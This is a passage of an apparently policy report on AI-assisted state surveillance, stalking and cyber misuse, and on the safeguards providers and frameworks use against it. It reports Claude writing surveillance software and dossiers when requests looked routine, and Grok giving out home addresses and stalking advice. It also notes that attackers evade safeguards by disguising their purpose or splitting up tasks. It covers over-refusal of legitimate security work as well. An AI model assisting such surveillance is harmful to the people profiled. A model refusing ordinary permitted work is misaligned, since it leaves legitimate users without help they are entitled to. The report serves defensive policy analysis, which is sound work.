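| Chinese police and state security (GTG-14021) | Automated data collection, wrote reports, named people for "control" | Held the surveillance records in a government database | One report, which Claude later wrote |
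| Mali's interception platform (GTG-50027) | Designed and wrote software | Collected the calls and messages; a local model wrote the dossiers | None |

Anthropic is the only source for most of this, but the S2T case has some outside support. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. The journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T surveillance product in 2023, based on a company brochure in leaked files from the Colombian military. The brochure closely matches what Anthropic saw, which supports the attribution, though, as advertising, it may exaggerate what the product can do.

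The account's user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned each author's likely location, political leaning and demographic group (such as clerical, military or diaspora), with a confidence rating. It also produced briefings in formal Arabic that looked like government documents and recommended counter-arguments. Anthropic caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that S2T had taken the later steps in the brochure, which included infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into devices.

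Nobody outside the company knows how often the labels were right. A security service that buys a list of "opponents" usually can't check it, and a confidence rating may just make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that a contractor for Chinese state security ran the operation in Syria, which involved direct contact with people there. The contractor wanted information on Uyghur units that had recently joined the new Syrian army and that China designates as terrorists. Separate tools had already copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude used these messages to compile profiles of people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The contractor also picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could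 put under pressure.

The contractor spoke no Arabic. Over several days, Claude wrote recruitment messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked the deception for mistakes. This is good evidence that Claude made the contractor more capable, although a state with interpreters could have done the same work without AI. Anthropic says the contractor offered money for reports on the units but doesn't say whether anyone accepted.

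In the religious affairs case, Anthropic's summary describes a Chinese intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts and now consists of one office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) repeats this claim. Anthropic's detailed account only partly supports it. The account describes what was probably a single operator using Claude in place of a team, but gives no earlier staff numbers or monthly total of investigations.

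If one person did produce 2,000 dossiers in a month of 22 eight-hour days, they would have spent about five minutes on each, so most of what Claude wrote would have gone into the files with little checking. The subjects included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement. The files contained birth dates, immigration dates and any scandals that could serve as leverage. The operator also collected floor plans of places of worship.

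The police and state security case covers three sets of users, including a municipal cyber police unit and a local state security bureau. The police unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked it for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau also wrote up the process as a manual for its staff.

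The third user, at a police academy, got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control". This could mean intercepting people on their way to file a complaint, summoning them for coercive questioning or monitoring their movements. Anthropic calls the user a student in one passage and an academic in another, so the list may have been an exercise. Anthropic does not say whether police acted against any of the ten.

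In Mali, one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako working with the state intelligence service, relied mainly on Claude to engineer a national interception platform. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Its features include recognising a person's voice across SIM cards, flagging people who use encryption and inferring secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the platform's dossier component could produce a file on any phone number without requiring one, because the check was off by default.

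Claude did not analyse the dossiers. The platform runs on the customer's own machines with local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude but not the finished system. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented abductions and detentions of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services, but Anthropic does not connect any of these abductions or detentions to the platform.

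### Where Claude refused and where it complied

Claude tended to refuse when a request stated a harmful purpose and to comply when it looked like ordinary office work or programming. This also happened with two linked Iranian units (GTG-34007). One of them claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, and it used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but fulfilled many of their requests for surveillance software, which can closely resemble ordinary software for displaying database records, such as a hospital's.

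This does not explain every failure. The religious affairs operator told Claude to take "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong an "evil cult", and used templates to request leverage over each person. The purpose was plain, yet Anthropic mentions no refusal. In the police and state security case, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude refused once and then complied in one of the three operations, and complied across many sessions in another.

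### Who becomes worth watching

According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. The groups targeted in Anthropic's cases fit this claim, since China monitored Uyghurs and Falun Gong long before LLMs existed. But governments may target more people within each group, because cheaper dossiers let an office cover ordinary members as well as leaders.

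The religious affairs operator compiled files on private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. This is only weak evidence that AI has led to surveillance of more private citizens, because China also watched ordinary believers before it had AI, and Anthropic provides no earlier figures for comparison.

### Individual stalkers

There is much less evidence about individual stalkers than about states. American court cases from 2025 and 2026 describe people who used chatbots while harassing someone. In the best-documented cases, the stalker usually supplied the personal details, and the chatbot encouraged him, wrote material for him or passed the details on. These cases do not show an agent finding a victim's address or working out their routine.

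Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports prosecutors' allegation that Brett Michael Dadig, from Pennsylvania, stalked 11 women in more than five states and treated ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend". ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to continue a podcast in which he threatened women, and to visit more gyms to meet them. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026). The plea doesn't establish how much ChatGPT influenced him, because none of the charges depends on it.

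In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her (Edelson PC, *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026). She alleges that one report gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and her 26%, and that he sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

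Doe also alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity involving mass-casualty weapons, and that staff restored it the next day. When she reported him that November, a support employee called the matter "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026. These are one side's claims. A judge later ordered that his account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Even in Doe's version of events, the reports came from what he typed about her, not from a search for information.

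James Florence, from Massachusetts, used chatbots to reveal where a victim lived. He harassed more than a dozen women over 16 years, and a federal court sentenced him to nine years in prison, according to the Department of Justice. He programmed at least three chatbots to pose as one of the women in sexual conversations with strangers. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address, which Florence had entered, and invite the stranger over, according to a Department of Justice court filing.

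Others have used AI to make sexual images of their victims. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) reports federal charges against a man accused of spreading AI-generated nude pictures of a student through fake accounts. In Michigan, another man pleaded guilty to cyberstalking with AI-generated pornography. Making such images does not require an agent, and they can do serious harm without revealing anything true about the victim.

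A 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend, and described her hobbies and the places she often went. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report, police checked on the woman and arrested him in May 2026. He pleaded guilty to stalking and threats and received eight years' probation. The records police read contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so they could not show whether it had helped, refused or tried to calm him down.

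### Tests with private people's addresses

Journalists have shown that a chatbot with web access can find people's addresses, though no court case has yet centered on this. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Dupré, December 2025) reports a test of the free version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, with the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for ten of them, outdated home addresses for seven, and work addresses for another four.

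In about a dozen cases, Grok returned details of other people, often with similar names. Someone relying on its answers would therefore have been more likely to reach a former home or a stranger's home than the person's current home. Grok often added phone numbers and relatives' addresses without being asked. In a second test, Dupré found that Grok would also give advice on stalking. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests for addresses.

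The following month, a privacy researcher asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four similarly refused at first (Sherman, 2026, *Dear Chatbots*). But he did not name anyone, so the test is weak evidence of what they would do with a real target. Gemini and ChatGPT then answered a follow-up question about where such information can be found. Sherman points out that abusers have for decades bought addresses from data brokers, which collect and sell personal details, and at least some of Grok's addresses came from one.

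Stalkers could therefore find addresses long before chatbots existed. A chatbot saves them some searching and perhaps a small fee, but a full agent could save them far more, as the dossiers on volunteers showed.

### What the law already forbids

Much of the conduct in these cases is illegal whether or not AI is involved. US federal law makes it a crime to repeatedly use the internet to harass or intimidate someone in a way that causes reasonable fear of serious harm or substantial emotional distress. The basic offence carries up to five years in prison, as the Department of Justice noted in the Michigan case. The Take It Down Act made it a federal crime in 2025 to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated images.

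Stalking law is much less useful before harassment starts. A person who compiles a file on someone and does nothing with it may cause no fear or distress, and prosecutors would have to prove what the person intended to do.

Data-protection law applies earlier, at least in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for compiling personal data, even if it is already public, and gives extra protection to information about political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and health. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2003 that such an exemption does not cover publishing other people's details on a website open to everyone. The hacktivist's service would plainly fall outside the exemption, and breaking into the databases was a separate crime.

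The United States has no comparable general federal law. Dupré notes that the databases behind Grok's answers generally don't violate federal privacy law, so compiling someone's address history can be lawful in the United States, whereas it would need a justification in France.

Neither kind of law does much to stop a state from surveilling its own citizens. The GDPR leaves national security to the EU's member states, and authoritarian governments control the police and often the courts that would enforce any limits. Mali had a relevant rule requiring a court order, but it offers little protection if the platform never checks for one.

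### Why victims may never find out

Compiling a file from public pages leaves no trace with the victim, who learns of it only if somebody tells them. The GDPR generally requires people who collect personal data from a source other than the person concerned to inform that person, but a stalker or a foreign intelligence service will not do so. The victim can also demand a copy of the data, but only if they know whom to ask.

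The person who runs an agent and the model's provider usually hold the best record of its work. Doe had no access to her former boyfriend's chats, so she based her allegations on the reports and emails he sent her and on a screenshot that showed the titles of his conversations. A more careful stalker would not have sent such material. Doe also alleges that OpenAI never warned the people named in his chats.

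Providers can tell the authorities, as OpenAI did in Florida, where the police then contacted the woman. Anthropic says it shared information on several of the surveillance operations with partners, but it does not mention telling the clergy, activists or chat group members whose profiles Claude had helped to write. Warning them would be difficult in some cases, because a message to a dissident could itself attract attention.

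Providers have little or no information to pass on when someone uses a stolen API key, an open-weight model or a local system such as Mali's platform.

Many uses of agents probably won't appear in court cases either. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant harassed someone, but not how the defendant found the victim's address, so investigators may have no reason to ask. The lack of court cases involving data-collecting agents is therefore only weak evidence that stalkers don't use them.

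## Safeguards applied by model providers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its users are, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen each request and reply, and later review activity across whole accounts. Each safeguard relies on different information, so one may catch what another misses. Few of them remain when people download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

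### From sign-up to ban

Providers first check users' identities. An ordinary account may require little more than an email address and a means of payment, while access to a provider's strongest cyber capabilities can require a passport. The check establishes who opened the account but not what they will ask the model to do, and an attacker with a stolen API key avoids it.

The request then reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful tasks by rewarding refusals of some requests and helpful answers to others. The model can consider everything in the conversation, including the user's stated purpose and the results its tools return. But it can't check whether the stated purpose is true, and it usually has no information about the user's other sessions or what another subagent is doing.

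Real-time classifiers check the request, the reply or both, and can stop the exchange. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic uses them on its most capable models to block prohibited activity such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. A provider can update a classifier without retraining the main model, which helps when a new kind of misuse appears.

A probe reads the numbers a model computes while processing text and looks for patterns associated with prohibited use. This takes little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. A probe may also detect signs of prohibited use that aren't apparent from a request's wording, although it has no more information about the user outside the conversation than a classifier does. hugobowne's *Section 3*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes probes that monitored three categories of cyber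 activity while Anthropic limited the model to vetted partners.

Account-level review covers many sessions over days or months. It can show that someone who asked for a network scanner was sorting stolen passwords a few days later. Reviewers need stored conversations for this, so Anthropic normally requires members of its verified access scheme to let it keep their data. Some organisations are exempt, so reviewers have much less to examine in their case.

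Providers ban accounts and share intelligence as a last step, often after some of the harm has occurred. An automated check caught GTG-1002, for example, but only after the group had begun its attacks. A ban stops the account, and sharing findings can help other providers recognise the same people when they switch services. Attackers try to evade all these safeguards by disguising their purpose or dividing up their work.

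### Why a single request reveals so little

Claude often refused the surveillance operators' openly harmful requests but wrote ordinary-looking software for them. Better training would not fully solve this because so many subtasks are dual-use.

A single request may reveal little about whether a user is an attacker. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to make a certain request. The request then raises the chance that its sender is an attacker from 0.01% to about 0.02%, which is too low to justify blocking them. If the same user makes ten different requests of this kind, and each is independent evidence, the odds increase by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This raises the chance to about 9%, which is enough to justify a closer look.

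A user's requests are related in practice, so a long record of them separates penetration testers and thieves from ordinary programmers. It does not separate testers from thieves, because both may make the same requests in the same order. To tell them apart, the provider needs evidence that the tester has permission.

Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is developing ways to detect patterns in how an agent combines its tasks, such as running unattended for long periods and deciding to move on to a new target. This should help find operations like GTG-1002, but authorised testers also run agents unattended, and more will do so as the agents improve.

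### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if few users are attackers. In a hypothetical example, a provider handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier flags 95% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the legitimate ones. A second check of the flagged sessions confirms 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the legitimate ones. This leaves about 86 malicious sessions and 100 legitimate ones.

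| Method | Malicious sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Classifier with one-tenth of the false-alarm rate | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Original classifier, then the second check | 86 | 100 | 46% |

The classifier alone would interrupt about 105 legitimate sessions for each malicious one. Adding the second check misses nine more attackers but removes 99% of the false alarms. This is a good reason to run a quick check on every session and a slower, more careful one on those it flags. The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes, but someone analysing malware to protect a company might set off both.

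False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. If a classifier had a false-alarm rate of 1%, and security professionals accounted for 2% of sessions but received all the false alarms, it would interrupt half of their sessions. The provider could accurately report the 1% rate even though the product was unusable for those professionals.

### How well the safeguards perform

AgentHarm, a benchmark published in 2024, was an early attempt to measure whether agents refuse harmful tasks. Most earlier tests had asked chatbots harmful questions. AgentHarm gave models simulated tools and 110 harmful tasks in areas such as cybercrime, fraud and harassment, then measured whether they refused and, if they did not, how much of each task they completed. Without attempts to bypass the safeguards, GPT-4o refused about half the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85%, and Mistral Large 2 almost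 none.

Those models are long out of date. The tasks were also openly harmful, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a model handles a request that looks innocent. Newer results come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reported harmless responses to 99.78% of clearly prohibited requests. The model refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and cybersecurity was one of the main areas affected. The test of prohibited requests can hardly distinguish newer models because the score is already close to 100%, and it used conversations rather than long agent tasks.

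In tests of cyber misuse in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from greater caution about cybersecurity in general. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful agent requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that on difficult requests, partly drawn from real use, it was safer while refusing fewer harmless ones. A developer can thus reduce both kinds of error if the model gets better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

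Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in an automated test, classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The test mainly concerned chemical weapons. Safeguards are harder to design for cybersecurity because thousands of people write exploits as part of their jobs, whereas few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous instructions on chemical weapons.

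Another way to measure safeguards is by how much they reduce a model's capabilities. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, but that the two models performed about the same with them. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, the company ran a retrospective test on the incident and believes its normal production safeguards would have prevented it. This is encouraging, but preventing one known incident is much easier than stopping attackers who change their approach each time they are blocked.

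Legitimate users have also seen fewer interruptions. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic expected the model's classifiers to trigger 85% less often than earlier ones. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the trigger rate fell from 42% to 5%. A rate of 42% on a general benchmark suggests that the earlier classifiers were catching a lot of harmless work, though a lower rate can also mean that a classifier misses more attacks.

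Mowshowitz also explains why Anthropic allows requests to look for flaws in source code, while its classifiers still block such requests for compiled programs. Looking for flaws in source code mostly helps the people who wrote it, whereas attackers more often target compiled programs, whose source code they do not have. The rule makes sense on average, but it also stops a hospital technician from checking an old program whose maker has gone out of business.

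### Verified access

Under verified access schemes, providers ask users to prove that they do security work. Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 and divided it into three tiers in October. Anthropic's document *Cyber Verification Program* gives the conditions.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Seats | Target decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit for organisations | 2 days |
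| Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers mainly do offensive work | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The most severe techniques | 25 | None |

Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details, and those applying for the two higher tiers must also carry out background checks. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

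To limit the misuse of stolen keys, the programme also requires members' API keys to expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest tier will not allow long-lived keys. Attackers used METR's stolen key for three weeks, so a seven-day limit could have ended that misuse much sooner. Identity checks are less effective against insiders, because a reputable company can still employ people with bad intentions. One of the students behind the Changsha exploit research had been an intern at a security company.

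Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing, a narrower scheme. It later extended the project to 150 more organisations, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. At the time, Anthropic expected models with similar cyber abilities to become more common within six to twelve months, and called robust safeguards against misuse an unsolved problem for the whole industry. Glasswing members have since moved to the Specialized Access tier, where Anthropic reviews new applicants with the US government.

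OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified users. This version refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled programs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that users who provide more proof that they are defenders can apply for higher tiers.

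At the time, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams with the roughly 40 organisations that had Mythos Preview. The difference has since narrowed. Individuals can now use newer Mythos models through Defense Access, while OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the companies. The standard version of Astra refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

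### Objections from researchers and smaller defenders

Independent researchers complain that the checks interrupt defensive work. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code to help explain a malicious software package that stole login details from programming agents, including Claude Code. Claude Code refused and pointed to the Cyber Verification Program. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), by a red-teamer, reports similar blocks in April and objects to Anthropic hand-picking who could use Mythos.

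These individual complaints do not show how often such blocks happen. Defense Access now covers malware analysis and is open to individuals, which probably resolves the first complaint for anyone willing to pay, show identification and let Anthropic store their data. Anthropic acknowledges that even approved users may meet some refusals and blocks.

Access for exploit development is harder for outsiders to get. Independent researchers cannot apply for Red Team Access, however good their record. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. These requirements are a reasonable way to exclude criminals with newly registered companies, but they also exclude honest new firms. Firms need separate approval to use the programme for client work, which is most of a penetration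 testing company's business.

Anthropic also considers the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Defenders in some countries may therefore find it hard to qualify for reasons they cannot change. Many small organisations have no security staff who could apply and depend on others to use these models for them, so slow approval for client work affects them too.

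Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue. A company that sells to defenders and also decides who counts as one has a reason to favour large customers, even if safety is its main concern. Publishing the schemes' approval rates by size of organisation would help outsiders judge whether this happens.

Without the schemes, providers would have to either help everyone with exploit development or help nobody, which would be worse. Automatic admission to the lower tier, with a quick appeal to a person, would resolve many of the complaints. The stricter checks on exploit development seem easier to justify, because one mistaken approval could harm many organisations.

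### The US government's restrictions in June 2026

In June, the US government began to influence who could use a model. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls led to the models' removal from public access, although Brennan Center (2026) describes them as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5.

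On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic's models had returned on 1 July.

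The same Center for American Progress article argues that these steps amount to licensing without clear authority from Congress. The left-leaning think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the rules are secret and that a president could use them to punish critics. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion about licensing. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

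The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that it is still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question of sharing matters for safety testing as well as diplomacy, because Britain's AISI relies on American companies for access to their models.

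The public restrictions lasted 19 days for Anthropic's models and 12 days for GPT-5.6. That is enough time to fix a specific fault in a safeguard, but very little time for organisations to repair their own systems. The restrictions also applied only to American companies. The FBI later found mostly Chinese models on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, so holding back an American release would have done little to prevent those attacks.

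### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of its safety work before release. One method is to remove cyberattack material from training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published an unusually clear test of this method when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

Moonshot noticed that its models became better at exploiting software flaws with further training, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both but kept general programming in the training. It then tested whether the filtered model and an unfiltered version could exploit recently disclosed flaws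 in real software within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |

The figures for the other models come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The unfiltered version had gained 57.2 percentage points over that predecessor, and filtering removed only 9.5 of them.

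This is probably because most of the skill needed to write an exploit is ordinary programming skill. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, work out why it fails and test a change already has much of the skill needed to attack it. A developer would have to make the model worse at programming to remove that skill as well.

The test does not show what more thorough filtering could achieve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new model probably kept security knowledge from its earlier training. Filtering from the beginning might remove more of it. Opus 5 also suggests that the choice of training tasks affects some skills more than others. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on offensive cyber tasks, and that Opus 5 found flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5 but was much worse at turning them into exploits.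 The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is less informative than Moonshot's.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On its own test, it met a narrower version of that aim, because the released model, K3.1 Pro, did not beat DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, although the unfiltered version would have. If the test is a fair guide, an attacker who can already download V4.1-Flash would gain little exploit-writing ability from K3.1 Pro.

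Comparing an open-weight model with the best closed ones is misleading when the closed models are tested without their safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The British and American government testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and it took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts. A criminal may find a weaker model that attempts every step more useful than a stronger one that refuses or reports them to its provider. K3.1 Pro has probably also narrowed the gap in ability, since it solves far more of Moonshot's exploit tasks than K3 did.

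Moonshot AI announced that it would publish the weights by 4 November. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot ban people who run the model privately, add a classifier to their copies or withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous ability in it. Others can also train the model further, which may undo the effect of the filtering. Moonshot can still release a safer version, but users can keep running the original.

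Open-weight models have benefits for defenders that hosted models do not match. Moonshot argues that openness lets more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. They can do this without sending private code to another company or applying for verified access, which some researchers and small firms want to avoid. Whether these benefits outweigh the help to attackers depends on how quickly those organisations find and repair their flaws, and many already struggle to install updates.

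Governments have few ways to restrict an open-weight model after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if they apply at the right points. AsiaOne reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that help find flaws. Neither approach can recall copies people already have. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can still screen requests and close accounts, so rules for these hosts would affect users who lack the hardware to run a model of nearly three trillion parameters themselves.

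## Controls proposed for agent frameworks, tools and websites

Controls can also be built outside the model, into the software around it, the websites and databases the agent uses, and the networks it attacks. Many of these controls depend on whoever runs the agent cooperating, so they are much better at preventing accidents than at stopping crime.

### Controls inside the framework

| Control | Who would run it | What it would hinder | Status |
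|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | The user, or an employer supervising staff | Any step that needs approval, such as using an exploit or publishing someone's address | In wide use |
| Sandbox | The user, an employer or a company hosting the agent | Theft of files from the agent's own machine, lateral movement from it | In wide use |
| Limits on network destinations | The same | Reconnaissance, first access, exfiltration, visits to sites that hold personal data | In use |
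| Proof that the target's owner consents | A company hosting the framework or the model | First access and everything after it | In use at some website scanners, not general for agents |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Someone other than the operator | No stage directly, but they help investigators afterwards | Ordinary logs are common, independent storage is mostly a proposal |
| Caps on speed and subagents | The model provider or a hosting company | Mass reconnaissance, bulk collection of personal data | Usage limits exist, subagent caps against misuse are a proposal |

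Someone who runs the framework on their own machine can remove all of these controls. Even if they leave the permission prompts on, the prompts only keep that person in charge of the agent. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the spies themselves gave the approvals.

Approval prompts restrain a malicious user only if someone else answers them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an "oversight layer" that would let a manager review what employees' agents do. An employer could use one to stop a worker from using a company agent against a colleague, but it would not affect a criminal working alone.

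Sandboxes and network limits can still protect outsiders when the agent's user is honest. Attackers sometimes hijack other people's agents, as GTG-50020 did with an AI vendor's evaluation system. GTG-50020 could not have obtained login details from that system if the vendor had kept the system from accessing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warn organisations about giving agents overly broad access to systems, data and tools.

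An agent can also attack outsiders by mistake. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most of the test agents that entered real systems in summer 2026 used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. The companies running the tests could have prevented at least some of these break-ins by letting the agents connect only to machines in the exercise.

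Requiring proof of consent is aimed at malicious users. Some commercial website scanners will not run until the customer proves control of the site, often by adding a code to its settings. A company hosting an attack framework could require the same proof before its agents contact a target. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer of ARTEX said the tool was for authorised testing within a defined scope, but such a statement does not prevent unauthorised use.

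A consent check also works imperfectly for real penetration tests. A client may hire a tester to attack a payroll system that runs on another company's servers, and the client's control of its own website doesn't show that the other company agrees. For personal data, a strict consent rule would prevent most reporting on people who don't want to be reported on. Such a rule would suit a commercial dossier service better than a general-purpose agent.

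*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to keep detailed logs of their own actions, which arguably makes them easier to examine than human agents. But to make a log tamper-resistant, the operator has to send each entry to a machine that someone else controls, and a criminal has no reason to do so. Hunt.io learned a lot from logs on the attackers' servers in Hong Kong, but investigators can't count on finding such records. For hosted models, the provider's stored conversations serve as an independent log, unless the provider has agreed not to keep them.

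Caps on spending and speed are more promising because the provider can enforce them. The attackers who used METR's stolen API key consumed nearly $29,000 of credits a day, so a limit of $2,000 a day would have cut their spending by about 93%. That limit might be impractical for an organisation that runs large tests, but it would suit many smaller customers.

A speed cap hinders a campaign against many targets far more than an attack on one. Under a cap of one new target an hour, the attacker in Unit 42's case would have needed about 19 days to try 460 organisations. The same cap would not slow an attacker interested in a single bank or a stalker who wants one address.

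*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers watch for agents that run many subagents, and pause them until the user confirms the activity, as banks do with suspicious payments. This would catch an agent that had gone beyond its instructions, but a malicious user would confirm the activity. To prevent misuse, the provider would have to review the activity rather than rely on the user's confirmation.

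### Identifying an agent and the person responsible

A website's operator may see a burst of requests from a rented server but be unable to tell whether an agent sent them, which company runs the agent or who gave it instructions. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has proposed, with several groups of co-authors, ways to make this information available.

*Visibility into AI Agents* proposes attaching an identifier to an agent's actions, for example as an extra line in each request to a website. The identifier could link to an "agent card" that describes the model, its tools and the people responsible for it. The website could check the card before accepting a payment, or report the identifier to the provider if something went wrong.

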